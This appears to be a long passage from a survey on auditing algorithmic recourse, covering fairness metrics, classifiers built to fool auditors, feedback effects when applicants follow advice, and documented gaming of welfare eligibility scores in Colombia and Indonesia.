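Testing the link is the hardest step, because the company never interviewed people with a mark of 7 and no sport and so has no record of how they would have done at the job. But in earlier rounds it may have hired people who scored exactly 9 in different ways, some with a mark of 9 and no sport and others with a mark of 6 and a sport. If playing a sport deserved three points, the two groups should do about equally well at the job, and if those with the sport do worse, three points is too many.

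Even this comparison could mislead, because if managers write warmer appraisals for colleagues who play sport, the appraisals would seem to justify the bonus. A sample of work marked with names removed would be better evidence. The company could also interview a few refused applicants, chosen at random, and follow up any it hires.

If the company drops the sport from the formula, all 200 applicants score 7, and at the old threshold it would invite nobody. A fair comparison keeps the number of interviews at 70. With identical scores, the company would have to either draw names at random, which would give each group 35 interviews on average, or find a more informative measure.

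### Counting the features that reverse refusals

Goethals and colleagues turn the counting step into a metric called PreCoF (Predictive Counterfactual Fairness). They begin with *explicit* bias, where a model uses a sensitive attribute such as sex or race directly. To find it, they train a model with that attribute among its inputs, change only that attribute in each refused person's record, and check whether the decision reverses. In data on American law students, 45 people predicted to fail the bar exam would have been predicted to pass if they had been recorded as white. Only three would have gained from the opposite change. The search can also change several sensitive attributes together, in case a model penalises Black women but not Black people or women in general.

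*Implicit* bias is harder to find. Here the model uses a neutral-looking feature that puts one group at a substantial disadvantage. Goethals and colleagues remove the sensitive attribute before training but keep a separate record of who belongs to which group. For each refused person they then change one feature at a time. A numerical feature takes values spaced evenly through the population's ranking, and a categorical feature takes up to ten of its most common values. The score for a feature is

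PreCoF = share of refused people in the protected group whom this feature alone would get approved − the same share in the other group

Their small example has five boys and five girls. A model predicts that a pupil will fail if they attend School 2 or have a low IQ. Three boys and two girls actually fail, but the model predicts failure for three boys and four girls. Changing the school reverses the prediction for all four girls and one of the three boys, so school scores 1 − 1/3 = 2/3. IQ scores 0 − 1/3 = −1/3. Hobby is the feature most closely tied to gender, but it scores zero because the model doesn't use it.

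This is an advantage over methods that look for a feature that could statistically explain the difference between groups. Goethals and colleagues show that one such method identifies hobby as a complete explanation in this example. A company could then excuse its model by citing a feature the model does not use.

But PreCoF would miss the club sport. Changing the sport alone would get all 40 refused people in group A and all 90 in group B invited, so the sport's score is 1 − 1 = 0. Dividing by the number of applicants in each group, instead of the number refused, gives 0.9 − 0.4, a difference of 50 percentage points. An auditor should calculate both versions of the score.

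Goethals and colleagues also tried refitting models on several public datasets. The gap in the table is the difference, in percentage points, between the two groups' rates of favourable predictions.

| Data and groups | Feature with the highest PreCoF | Gap, all features | Gap without the sensitive attribute | Gap without that feature as well | Accuracy, first and last model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
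| US incomes, men and women | Marital status | 17.0 | 17.1 | 16.8 | 86.3%, 86.3% |
| Young offenders in Catalonia, locals and foreigners | National group | 17.5 | 11.9 | 1.0 | 72.0%, 70.8% |
| School grades, boys and girls | School attended | 4.3 | 11.5 | 6.6 | 73.9%, 70.3% |
| US law students, white and non-white | Law school admission test | 15.9 | 14.3 | 7.5 | 89.9%, 89.6% |

The Catalan result is the clearest, because national group is nearly equivalent to being foreign, and removing it nearly closes the gap. But the evidence is thin, because the test data contained only 28 foreigners whom the model expected to reoffend. The reported gap is also 11.9 points, while the two rates printed beside it differ by only 6. In the income data, removing marital status has almost no effect, probably because another column still records who is a husband. This is why the auditor has to repeat the count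 after refitting.

In the school data, removing gender made the gap larger. Girls had higher average grades than boys, but more of them went to the school with lower grades, and the model penalized them for attending it. Without gender as an input, the model could no longer offset that penalty. Goethals and colleagues compare this to the algorithm that set A-level grades in England during the pandemic in 2020, which raised predicted grades at small private schools and lowered them at large state schools, so strong pupils at weak schools got lower grades than they deserved.

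PreCoF tests only changes to a single feature, so it can be misleading when one group is further from the threshold. On data connected with COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, every feature appeared more often in the results for people who were not African American. This was because they were closer to a favourable prediction, so one change was more often enough, and not because the model treated them worse. The low counts for African Americans reflected their greater distance from a favourable prediction, and an auditor would be wrong to read them as evidence that the model was unbiased.

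Organisations often leave sensitive attributes out of their models, and *Counterfactual Fair Opportunity* (2023) proposes further metrics for detecting bias in such models.

### When is a link defensible?

Counting alone cannot determine whether a law school should use its admission test. Goethals and colleagues leave that question to policymakers and legal experts, partly because the answer depends on what is being decided. Height might be a fair criterion for choosing a firefighter, but for choosing a chief executive it would probably just be a proxy for gender.

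American employment law makes a similar distinction. Kassam and Marino (2022), in *Algorithmic Racial Discrimination*, explain that a strength test can be legal for firefighters even if more men than women pass it, because the job needs strength. The same test would be illegal for teachers. They also describe a rule that counts against an employer that selects one group at less than four-fifths of the rate for the most successful group. In the invented screen, group B's rate is 10 per cent and group A's is 60 per cent, a ratio of one-sixth, so the company would have to show that the job needs people who played a club sport.

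Showing that a feature predicts the target may not be enough to justify using it. Kassam and Marino discuss a hypothetical insurer whose algorithm finds that people who visit a free website about a genetic mutation later make larger claims. The correlation could be real, because people with the mutation are more likely to visit the site and to need expensive care. Charging visitors more would still discriminate against people with the mutation, but it would be fair by the insurance industry's usual standard that premiums should match expected losses. Better data would not resolve this dispute, since both sides can accept that the visitors cost more.

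An auditor should therefore report how strong the link is and how it probably works, and let people with the authority decide whether the link justifies the difference.

### Comparing how hard approval is

Another family of methods compares the effort that groups need to win approval. In a 2019 paper on equalising recourse, Vivek Gupta and colleagues defined unfairness as a difference between groups in the average effort that recourse takes, and proposed ways to train models that reduce this difference. Later researchers call this average among refused people the *burden*. The invented screen passes the test because the burden is 80 hours in each group.

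Kavouras, Giannopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness Aware Counterfactuals for Subgroups*, show that averages can mislead even among refused people. In their example, a company's software denies promotion to ten employees, five of each race. Reversing the decision takes an average effort of 2 for race 0 and 2.2 for race 1, so the software looks unfair to race 1. But one employee of race 1 needs an effort of 6, and the other four need at most 2. If nobody can realistically manage more than 2, then 80 per cent of the refused employees of race 1 can win promotion but only 60 per cent of those of race 0, and the software looks unfair to race 0 instead.

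They therefore recommend comparing the whole distribution, meaning the share of each group that could win approval at each budget. They also offer measures that need no cost function. One compares the share of each group that has any route to approval, and another counts how many different changes would work for a given share of the group.

Kavouras and colleagues distinguish between people who each choose the change that takes them the least effort and a group that receives the same change, such as when a company runs one training programme for all its staff. Two groups can need equal effort when their members choose individually, but if one mostly needs better productivity and the other mostly needs higher-value projects, a productivity course will help only the first group.

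Their program, FACTS, searches for subgroups in which the two sexes or races fare differently:

1. Find combinations of features that are common among refused people in both groups, such as married clerks who work full time.
2. Take candidate changes from combinations that are common among approved people.
3. Apply each change to everyone in a subgroup, and count how many decisions it reverses for each sex or race.
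4. Rank the subgroups by the size of the difference, once for each definition of fairness.

They tested it on a model that predicts from census records whether someone earns more than $50,000. Among married, full-time administrative clerks, changing the record to a managerial job with overtime reversed the prediction for 72 per cent of the men, but no change did so for at least 70 per cent of the women. Among white people in their forties who had never married and did not live with family, changing the record to married reversed the prediction for just over 70 per cent of the women, but no change reached 70 per cent for the men. A decent adviser would not recommend marriage in a letter, but an auditor needs to know that the model responds to marital status.

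These rankings can mislead. FACTS gave the group of unmarried people an infinite unfairness score because at least one change cleared the 70 per cent mark for women and none did for men. Yet the shares of women and men with any route to approval differed by only 11 percentage points. The program also ranked more than 10,000 subgroups, some containing little more than 1 per cent of the refused people of each sex, so a few large differences could arise by chance. An auditor should check the worst-looking subgroups on fresh data before accusing anyone of bias.

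Kavouras and colleagues describe a causal test by Julius von Kügelgen and colleagues, under which recourse is fair to a person if it would take them the same effort in an imaginary world where they belonged to the other group and everything that depends on group had changed too. In the invented screen, someone in group B might have played a club sport if they had grown up in group A, and recourse would then have taken them no time instead of 80 hours. If group B would have played sport at group A's rate, 60 of them would have had a sport instead of 10, so at least 50 of the 90 refused people would have been spared those 80 hours. The causal test therefore detects the unfairness that an average over refused people misses.

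Comparing a person with an imagined version of that person with a different gender or race can reveal a biased proxy, but only by assuming what would have happened in a world nobody can observe. Kavouras and colleagues consider the approach impractical for this reason. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh add that the comparison requires a view of what gender and race are, for example to decide whether a man imagined as a woman keeps his career history.

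*Fair Recourse for All* (2026) aims to ensure both individual and group fairness in counterfactual explanations themselves. An auditor should still search the original model, because explanations adjusted to treat groups alike could hide a rule that treats them differently.

### Models built to pass the audit

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, trained models that look fair to an auditor but secretly offer one group a much easier route to a better result. Many recourse programs start at a person's current record and change it step by step in whichever direction improves the result. They can get stuck at a difficult solution when an easier one lies elsewhere. Slack and colleagues trained their models so that an ordinary search gets stuck in this way for both groups. The training also produced a small shift that the model's owner can secretly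 apply to the records of the favoured group, so that the same search finds the easier route. In one illustration, the shift changes a man's recorded age by half a year.

In one test, a model built by Slack and colleagues predicted which American communities had violent crime. The ordinary search found an average cost of 35.7 for mostly Black communities and 35.3 for the others, which looks fair. After the secret shift, the cost for the others fell to 1.8. The model was 80.9 per cent accurate, compared with 81.2 per cent for one without the manipulation. On German credit data, the shift roughly halved the cost for men. The bias wasn't always well hidden. In one test on the crime data, the ordinary search showed a gap between the groups, with costs of 49.6 and 42.6. Slack and colleagues built these models to expose a weakness, and they don't report any company doing the same.

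Starting the search from a slightly random point was the most effective defence they tried. On the crime data, it cut the hidden advantage from about 20 times to 1.2 times, and the manipulated model's accuracy fell to 75.3 per cent. Searching over fewer features and requiring a smaller model also helped, but a model a quarter of the size was only about 72 per cent accurate.

A solver that proves it has found the smallest change can't get stuck at a larger one. PreCoF avoids the problem by checking a fixed list of values for every feature. But its list is coarse, and it changes one feature at a time, so it could miss a secret shift that changes many features slightly.

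### Choosing a flattering explanation

A decision-maker can mislead people without altering the model. When a complex model refuses someone, thousands of different changes to the applicant's details may each be enough to reverse the decision, and someone has to choose which to show. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh call a self-serving choice *explanation hacking*, by analogy with p-hacking, in which researchers try one analysis after another until a result looks statistically significant. The bank in their example could tell the 65-year-old about debt and never mention age. It could also give customers and regulators different but true explanations of the same decision.

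Tailoring advice to each applicant makes this easier, because every preference the software accounts for is another reason to leave something out. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh also worry that advice shifts responsibility onto the applicant. In their example, a landlord used illegally flammable materials and, after a fire, tells the tenants that it would not have spread if they had kept fewer books along the walls.

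Sullivan and Kasirzadeh conclude that explanations should first help people understand why the model made its decision, even if the main reason is something nobody can change. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano value advice because it helps people plan, but Sullivan and Kasirzadeh reply that knowing which options are unavailable also helps with planning. An organisation can provide both advice and an audit explanation, as König and colleagues suggest.

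An auditor can prevent much of this by fixing the search method, the costs and the list of features before seeing any results, and by publishing the counts for every feature. But this could help someone build a manipulated model, because the attack by Slack and colleagues assumes that the model's owner knows which search the auditor will use. To avoid this, the auditor could publish the method but draw its random starting points only after the company has handed over the model.

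### Equal recourse to the wrong target

Equal burdens do not make a score valid. Suppose the company responds to the audit by also giving three points for singing in a school choir. In group B, 50 of the 90 refused people sang in one. Everyone in group A who sang in one also had a sport. The company now refuses 40 people in each group, and the average burden is 32 hours in both, but an interview still depends on sport and singing, neither of which the company has connected with the job.

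The test mark could have the same fault. If the test measures something the job doesn't need, people in both groups could still spend 80 hours on useless study after both bonuses are removed. Recourse audits can easily miss this, because a test mark looks like a reasonable feature and may recur equally often in both groups. As with the health score trained on cost, someone has to compare the outcome the model predicts with what the organisation wants.

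Kassam and Marino object to equal metrics for a different reason. They argue that racial discrimination should be judged by whether using an algorithm widens or narrows existing inequality, and that an auditor cannot determine this from equal error rates or equal treatment by the model. On their view, the auditor would also have to find out what happens to people in each group after the decision.

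## Predicting what happens when many people follow the advice

An audit of a fixed rule tests one applicant at a time and keeps everyone else's record unchanged. This works well enough if only a few people act on the advice in their letters. If hundreds do, their new records and later repayments enter the lender's files, and the lender eventually fits its next model to those files. Following the advice therefore changes the data used to build the next model, which in turn determines whether the advice still works.

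### A tipping point in the loan example

The invented lender approves anyone who scores 74 or more. Suppose its files contain 500 borrowers with two months of savings and three credit cards. They got their third card in the ordinary way, and 390 of them (78 per cent) repaid. Refused applicants with two cards now open a third because the lender's letter told them to. They reach the same record, the lender approves them, and they repay at 70 per cent, just as they would have done with two cards. When the lender refits its model, it can't tell the two groups apart. With *n* newcomers, the repayment rate for this record is

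(390 + 0.7*n*) / (500 + *n*)

| Newcomers | Pooled repayment rate | Refitted decision |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.0% | Approve |
| 100 | 76.7% | Approve |
| 500 | 74.0% | Approve, just |
| 1,000 | 72.7% | Refuse |
| 2,000 | 71.6% | Refuse |

With more than 500 newcomers, the rate is below 74 and the refitted rule rejects everyone with this record. People who open a third card after that spend €50 and still aren't approved. The rule also rejects anyone like the original 500, who are still just as likely to repay but lose their approval because of what other people did.

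This assumes that the lender estimates each record separately, as a decision tree can. Refitting a straight-line formula would instead lower the weight on cards for all applicants. In the simpler case, the number of newcomers it takes to tip a record, for each person already there, is

(old rate − threshold) / (threshold − newcomers' rate)

For three cards this is 4/4 = 1. For four cards the original formula predicts 86 per cent, so it takes 12/4 = 3 newcomers for each original borrower. Once the three-card record has tipped, the cheapest advice is to get two new cards for €100, and the same process starts with the four-card record.

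Savings don't have this problem because new savers repay as well as established ones. The repayment rate for the two groups combined stays at 75 per cent however many new savers there are.

### Advice that still works after refitting

In 2025, König and colleagues named this property *performative validity*. Advice is performatively valid for a group of records if the refitted model accepts every record in the group that the original model accepted. They assume that the threshold stays fixed and that the refitted model is the most accurate one possible for the mixture of old data and data from people who followed the advice, and they require the condition to hold for every such mixture. The card advice therefore fails even if only 50 people ever follow it, because it would fail with 501.

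König and colleagues prove that advice passes if a person's new record already contains everything their action could reveal about the outcome. The card advice doesn't meet this condition, because a lender that learned a borrower had opened their third card on its advice should lower its estimate from 78 to 70 per cent.

When there are no hidden common causes, they find only two possible sources of failure. Advice can tell people to change an effect feature, or the decision or the advice can depend on an effect feature even though people change something else. (The credit card falls outside this theorem, because steady income is a hidden common cause, but it fails in the same way.)

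Their example of changing an effect feature is a closed psychiatric ward that decides each day whether a patient may go out. It adds the patient's general risk score, a cause of that day's risk, to the result of a quick mood examination, an effect of that risk. If patients learn to give better answers in the examination, the answers stop being informative. After refitting, the ward relies more on the general score and again refuses the patients for whom that score is unfavourable.

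The other source of failure is more surprising because it can spoil advice about a genuine cause. In König and colleagues' example, a company wants to interview applicants who are at least 50 per cent likely to be qualified. Half of all applicants have a degree. Whether applicants are qualified depends on whether they have a degree and on their autonomy, which the company can't observe and which is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Applicants with a degree are qualified if their autonomy is above 0.45, and those without a degree are qualified if it is above 0.55. Everyone with a degree is active on GitHub, but people without a degree are active only if they are qualified.

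| Record | Share qualified | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| No degree, no GitHub activity | 0% | Refuse |
| No degree, GitHub activity | 100% | Interview |
| Degree, GitHub activity | 55% | Interview |

The company advises the people it refused to get a degree. They all have an autonomy of 0.55 or less, because anyone above that would have been active on GitHub. The degree makes those between 0.45 and 0.55 qualified, and they are 0.10/0.55, or about 18 per cent, of the people refused. If people who followed the advice make up a fifth of the degree holders in the new data, the share of degree holders who are qualified is 0.8 × 55 + 0.2 × 18, or about 48 per cent. The refitted model then refuses everyone with a degree. By the formula above, 16 newcomers for every 100 original degree holders are enough to cause this.

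The degree was genuine and helped some people, but the company had selected the people it was least likely to help. An improvement-focused method that required at least a 50 per cent chance of becoming qualified would not have recommended the degree to them. An auditor should therefore check how likely the advice is to succeed, as well as whether it targets a cause of being qualified.

König and colleagues also identify two conditions under which advice that leaves effect features alone is safe. One is that chance influences are drawn afresh before the person reapplies, as when a patient's mood varies from day to day. The other is that the unobserved influences can be inferred from the record equally well before and after the change, which holds in many simple models, including linear ones with added noise.

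### How far acceptance fell in simulations

They then simulated five invented settings and one built from data on college students' first-year grades. Each setting had one feature that was a cause of the outcome and one that was an effect of it. Refused applicants followed the advice, and those who did supplied a third of the data used to refit the model.

In the college setting, counterfactual explanations and causal recourse both told people to change the effect feature. After the refit, the acceptance rate among people who had followed the advice fell by 79 to 81 percentage points, so at most about a fifth of them still got in. The rate fell by 85 to 98 points in four of the invented settings. In the fifth, which combined nonlinear relationships with multiplied noise, it fell by 1 point for two of the methods and 16 for another. Improvement-focused recourse left the acceptance rate unchanged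 in all six settings.

König and colleagues made the effect feature the easier one to change because they wanted the methods to give different advice. The results therefore show how bad outcomes can get when gaming is easy and everyone follows the advice, but not how often real lenders or colleges face those conditions. The improvement-focused method also used accurate causal knowledge of the simulated world, a kind of knowledge no lender has.

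### Does recourse make decisions less accurate?

Advice can increase the number of wrong decisions even before anyone refits the model. *The Risks of Recourse in Binary Classification* (Fokkema, Garreau and van Erven, 2023) compares the error rate of the same classifier with and without recourse. At one extreme, the *compliant* case, people who acquire a new record do as well as those who already had it. At the other, the *defiant* case, their chance of a good outcome does not change.

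The cheapest advice takes people just to the decision boundary, which for the most accurate classifier is where good and bad outcomes are equally likely. Suppose a refused person has a chance *p* of repaying, where *p* is below one half. Refusing them is a mistake with probability *p*. If they move to the boundary and truly improve, approving them is a mistake with probability ½. If they don't improve, it is a mistake with probability 1 − *p*. The chance of a mistake therefore rises by

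compliant: ½ − *p*

defiant: 1 − 2*p*

Refusing someone with a 10 per cent chance of repaying has a 10 per cent chance of being the wrong decision. Once they follow the advice and are accepted, the chance of error rises to 50 per cent if they have become more likely to repay, or 90 per cent if they haven't. In a simulated example where everyone who was refused follows the advice, the overall error rate rises from about 10 per cent to 31 per cent if they all improve, and to 50 per cent if none do.

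The result is weaker for a less accurate classifier. In the defiant case, errors increase whenever most of the refused people who take the advice really are bad risks. The compliant case requires a wider margin, which depends on how far the classifier's boundary is from the true one. Fokkema and colleagues found exceptions when they tested ten classifiers on public data. On census data, using Wachter and colleagues' search method, the error rate of a logistic regression rose from 21 to 30 per cent, but that of gradient-boosted trees fell from 15 to 5 per cent. Nobody in these datasets had followed any advice, so the researchers used a separate model to estimate the outcomes, assuming that everyone complied.

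Fokkema and colleagues conclude that recourse is not reliably beneficial and needs rethinking. Their measure does not support so broad a conclusion, because it counts mistakes but not the value of the decisions. Suppose the invented lender earns €26 on each loan repaid and loses €74 on each default, so that it breaks even when the chance of repayment is 74 per cent.

| Applicant's action | Chance of repayment | Decision | Expected cost of mistakes | Expected profit |
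|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | Refuse | €18.20 | €0 |
| Save one more month | 75% | Approve | €18.50 | €1 |
| Open a third card | 70% | Approve | €22.20 | −€4 |

A mistaken refusal costs the lender the profit it would have made on the loan. Saving makes the decision very slightly worse by this standard, yet the lender makes money and the applicant gets a loan they will probably repay. A fall in accuracy is a reason to look more closely at who followed the advice and how they did. An auditor should report profits, defaults and benefits to applicants alongside it.

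### Moving the threshold

A lender that expects people to follow its advice has a reason to cancel the effect in advance. If everyone can easily open a card and gain 8 points, the lender can raise its threshold from 74 to 82. An applicant who scores 74 then has to open a card to get the loan, while an applicant who scores 70 reaches only 78 and is still refused. Fokkema and colleagues show that when the change makes nobody more likely to repay and the lender can shift its rule to match, its lowest achievable error rate is the same as with no recourse at all. The same people get loans, but some of them must open a card first. If the change does make people more likely to repay, the lender gains, because some borrowers it would have approved anyway must become safer before they get the money.

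When places are limited and many people follow the advice, the threshold rises without anyone planning it. Jabbari keeps the scoring formula fixed and accepts the top 40 per cent of applicants. Advice to reach the old cut-off took effort to follow but hardly increased acceptance among those first refused, because many of them reached it together and the cut-off rose. Aiming higher worked better but took more effort. On German credit data, with higher targets, 31.2 per cent of the refused got in if everyone followed their advice. If half did, 20.9 per cent got in, which is two-thirds of the benefit for half the total effort, since followers faced less competition. Each of them still took a place from someone else, because even perfect advice can't increase the number of places.

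### Refitting again and again

A lender that refits once will probably do so again, and applicants will respond to each new rule. Avasarala and colleagues modelled this cycle in July 2026. Their score is a weighted sum of features, and each person chooses the action that gives the largest rise in score after subtracting its cost. This *best response* has a simple formula:

action = (*κ*/2) × *C*⁻¹ × *G* × *w*

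Here *w* is the list of weights in the score, and *C* contains the costs of changing each feature. *G* describes how a change in one feature spreads to others through the causal graph, and *κ* sets how strongly people respond. The lender collects the changed records and outcomes, fits new weights, and publishes them to a new group of applicants. The process reaches a *stable point* when refitting produces the same weights.

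A simplified version has one feature, the number of projects an applicant has published. Suppose a company predicts skill by multiplying that number by a weight. Every applicant starts with ten projects and a skill of 10, so the correct weight is 1. Each applicant then buys ready-made projects, which add nothing to their skill. The number they buy is five times the weight.

| Round | Weight | Projects after buying | Weight that now fits |
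|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 15.0 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 13.3 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 13.8 | 0.73 |
| 4 | 0.73 | 13.7 | 0.73 |

The company now predicts everyone's skill correctly and its rule has stopped changing, but each applicant still buys about 3.7 useless projects. An organisation that monitors only its accuracy and the stability of its weights would not notice the problem.

A stable rule may also not be the best one. At each refit, the company looks for the most accurate rule for the data that the previous rule produced. If it could foresee people's responses, it might choose different weights from the start.

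Avasarala and colleagues tested two ways of updating the rule, refitting it completely and moving it in small steps towards a better fit. They ran both on loan applications generated from an invented causal model with seven features, and on records of 30,000 credit-card clients in Taiwan, condensed into six features. On the Taiwanese data, complete refitting settled within a few rounds at every response strength tested. On the invented loan data, it settled when people responded weakly, but not at response strengths of *κ* = 5, 10 or 15. The small steps kept shrinking on both datasets, although some runs ended before they met the stopping rule.

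With constants estimated from the data, the mathematical guarantee of convergence holds only for *κ* up to about 0.00000001, a tiny part of this range. Because the proof has to allow for the worst case everywhere, it doesn't show where refitting will fail in practice, and a lender has to find that out by simulation.

These tests measure how much the weights change from round to round, the prediction error after simulated responses, and how close the stable weights are to the best a long search could find. The stable rule had a lower error than a rule fitted once to the original data, and its advantage grew as people responded more strongly. The tests don't measure whether people who followed advice got their loans or repaid them. For the Taiwanese clients, Avasarala and colleagues replaced the recorded defaults with a fitted model's predictions.

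The model also assumes that everyone changes by the same amount, including people already well above any threshold. Its score has no constant term. If it had one, the lender could subtract the usual inflation from every score and leave the weights unchanged. This would not solve the problem for a real lender, because real applicants differ in how much they can change and in whether they act at all.

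### A simulation to run before release

*Endogenous Macrodynamics in Algorithmic Recourse* (Altmeyer, Dobiczek and colleagues, 2023) provides a template with open code. In each of 50 rounds, the program picks 5 per cent of the people labelled as bad cases in the data, changes their records to follow the advice, and retrains the model. It then measures how far the data have moved, how often the old and new models classify people differently, and how well the new model performs on unaltered test records. On one invented dataset, the models ended up classifying almost a quarter of people differently. On a set of credit-card defaults, average performance fell by more than 10 points on the F-score, a measure from 0 to 100 that is lowered by both wrong approvals and missed good cases.

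An auditor needs to change one assumption made by Altmeyer and colleagues, who count everyone who followed the advice as a good case, whatever they would really have done. A model refitted on that assumption treats people just over the line as safe and becomes more lenient. In the loan example, recording 500 newcomers as certain to repay would raise the pooled rate from 78 to 89 per cent, even though 30 per cent of them defaulted. An employer could make the same mistake by training its screen on whom it hired instead of on how they performed. Whether the rule tightens or loosens therefore depends on the outcome chosen for the refit.

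A version for a lender could run as follows:

1. **Keep a copy of the current rule and a set of untouched test records.** Generate the real advice letters for everyone the rule refuses.
2. **Vary how many people act.** Try 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 per cent, and let people choose the cheapest item they can afford.
3. **Vary how much they improve.** Give followers the outcomes of people who already had the new record, then the outcomes they would have had anyway, then something in between.
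4. **Refit as the lender would.** Use its real schedule and its real training outcome, and add new applicants each round. If places are limited, recalculate the cut-off too.
5. **Count the people affected.** Record how many followers the new rule accepts, how many previously approved people it refuses, and how many borrowers default, separately for each group.

Advice can help some groups much more than others. When Jabbari chose advice to balance overall cost and acceptance on census data, 84 per cent of eligible men received a recommendation, but only 67 per cent of eligible women did. Acceptance rose by 23 points for the men and 11 for the women.

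The third step usually has the greatest influence on the result. For the 500 borrowers with three cards, it gives these tipping points:

| Newcomers' true repayment rate | Newcomers needed to reach the tipping point |
|---|---|
| 60%, if card debts get them into trouble | 143 |
| 70%, if the card does nothing | 500 |
| 73% | 2,000 |
| 74% or more | Never |

A lender that expects 300 people to open a card can't tell from the table whether its rule will keep working, because it doesn't know which row applies. The table does show what the lender needs to find out first, and a small trial of the advice could narrow the range. Estimating how many people will act at all requires field evidence.

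### Signals to monitor afterwards

The lender can get an early warning by counting new cards, which show up as soon as people reapply, while defaults may take a year to appear. If the lender records when each applicant acquired a feature and whether it had advised them to, it can see the number of newcomers to the three-card group approach 500 well before the next refit.

| Signal | Earliest sign | Likely meaning |
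|---|---|---|
| A recommended record becomes much more common | When people reapply | People may be following the advice |
| Newcomers to that record repay less often than people who already had it | When repayments fall due | The advice rewards gaming, or helps less than expected |
| The weight on a recommended feature shrinks | At the next refit | The feature is losing its link with repayment |
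| The rule refuses people who did what their letter said | When they reapply after a refit | The advice no longer works |
| The rule refuses established good risks | After a refit | The record has passed its tipping point |

The first two signals are more informative together. Horowitz and Rosenfeld show that gaming changes both how common a record is and how often people with that record succeed. Changes to causal features affect only how common the record is, as long as the unrecorded causes are unrelated to the recorded ones. It is therefore a good sign if many people start saving and repay as well as earlier savers. The condition about unrecorded causes matters because people who took degrees on the company's advice did worse than earlier graduates, even though a degree was a cause of skill.

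Other events can produce the same signals, such as a recession or a bank that starts giving cards to everybody. The data may contain traces of the cause. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (Barboza, 2026) reports that changes with different causes left different patterns in simulated data. But standard software for detecting changes in incoming data doesn't identify whether the model's own decisions are responsible, as *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) points out. That paper instead proposes an experiment that replaces the model's predictions for some incoming cases with a fixed pattern, which flips at regular intervals. If cases of a certain kind become more common whenever the pattern favours them, the predictions are probably the cause.

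The method worked best with long intervals and many cases assigned to the pattern, but it raised false alarms in up to 20 per cent of simulations in which predictions had no effect. A lender could hardly approve and refuse people according to a pattern, but it could randomise when it sends a new kind of advice letter. If three-card applications rise only where the letters have been sent, the advice is the likely cause, and the lender can withdraw it before the next refit.

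## Checking how people respond in practice

The invented lender most needs to know how many refused applicants will open a third card and how well they will then repay, and a simulation can't show either. Economists have measured how people respond to real scores in public benefits, consumer credit and hiring. We can compare these studies by who changed the record, how much money or effort it took them, and whether the target changed too.

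### Officials who learned the formula

In the 1990s Colombia began to score families from 0 (poorest) to 100 to decide who could use its social programmes. Interviewers went door to door asking about housing, utilities, schooling, family and income. Each municipality then entered the answers into central government software that calculated the score. In urban areas, a family with a score of 47 or less qualified for subsidised health insurance. *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (Camacho and Conover, 2010) analysed the records of about 18 million urban residents from 1994 to 2003, roughly 40 per cent of the country's population.

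Some time after July 1997, the government explained the formula to municipal officials in a presentation and a pamphlet. From 1998, many more people scored just below 47 than just above it. There had been no consistent jump like this before, and it grew over the following years. The formula doesn't create the jump by itself, since the scores from its roughly 16 billion possible combinations of answers form a smooth curve around 47. Camacho and Conover also applied the formula to national household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003, in which people had little reason to look poor, and found no jump. If the recession of 1999 had caused the jump, it should also have appeared in the 2003 survey.

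To find out who was responsible, they recalculated each score from the recorded answers. Most matched, so anyone who lowered a score had usually changed the answers rather than the score itself. They then searched for families with almost identical answers in the same municipality and month, and found about 415,000 people in such families. Of these, 97 per cent scored below the threshold, compared with about half of the people in the 1993 survey. One municipality recorded interviews with some 45,000 people on a single day. All had a score of 31 and the same schooling, earnings and possessions, and the same supervisor, coordinator and data-entry clerk had handled every file. These people lived in different neighbourhoods, so neighbours copying each other's answers could hardly explain the match.

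The motive was probably political. The jump was larger in the six months before a mayoral election if the previous one had been close. A rise of one standard deviation in competitiveness was associated with a rise of 0.18 standard deviations in the jump, but only during the campaign period. Before officials had the formula, many people believed that an interview was enough to qualify, and officials carried out more interviews just before elections.

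Camacho and Conover estimate, very roughly, that three million people had their scores changed. That is about a third of the number who should have qualified, and the cost was about 7 per cent of the health and social security budget. Every municipality could get the formula at about the same time, so the study has no comparison group that lacked it. The evidence that the formula had an effect therefore depends on the timing and exact position of the jump. The study can't measure lies by individual families, because these could shift scores without producing a jump at 47. Nor can it establish how many of the three million needed help, because some families just above the line may have been poor in ways the score missed.

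In 2003 Colombia introduced a new questionnaire and kept its formula secret. People still found ways to manipulate the system, according to later research that Camacho and Conover cite.

An auditor can check any score with a fixed threshold by counting cases on either side of it, searching for near-duplicate files and recalculating scores from the stored answers. Four Colombian municipalities had recorded whole-number scores that the formula could not have produced, all below the threshold.

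### Households that hid their televisions

Indonesia also uses household possessions to predict who is poor, but has never published its formula. Every three or four years, interviewers visit millions of homes to ask what people own. Economists worry that this kind of census acts like a tax on the things it lists, because a family may give up a useful phone or a better toilet to stay eligible. For a household that fully understood the Indonesian formula, the implied tax would be about 15 per cent of extra consumption.

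Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues (2020), in *The (lack of) distortionary effects of proxy-means tests*, tested this worry by working with the government to randomly vary the questions across all 34 provinces in the 2015 census, which covered 25 million households. In some provinces the census asked about flat-screen televisions, and in the others about the number of rooms. Separately, it asked about active SIM cards in some provinces and modern toilets in the others. Families had reason to think the new questions mattered, because officials had held meetings across the country to explain what the census was for, and 26 of the 29 asset questions from the previous census had appeared again. The final formula used none of the new questions, but the public didn't know that.

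About six months later, a separate national survey asked some 290,000 households about all four items. Where the census had asked about televisions, the share of households that reported owning one was 1.7 percentage points lower. Only about 11 per cent of households owned one, so this was a relative drop of 15 per cent.

Television sales did not fall. Sales in those provinces would have had to drop by 61 per cent to cut ownership by 15 per cent in six months, but the retailers' figures rule out a drop of more than about 4 per cent. Banerjee and colleagues therefore attribute at least 96 per cent of the missing televisions to underreporting. A year later, the difference in reported ownership had disappeared. The other three questions had no detectable effect on what people reported. Phone companies' records also showed no sign that people had given up SIM cards, though this estimate is less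 precise.

Banerjee and colleagues offer an explanation, which they call speculative, for why households may have denied owning televisions in particular. They calculated that, for many owners, denying a television would raise the chance of qualifying by 12 percentage points, compared with 3.5 to 7 points for the other items. A television is also easy to hide under a sheet, while an interviewer who walks through the house can count the rooms.

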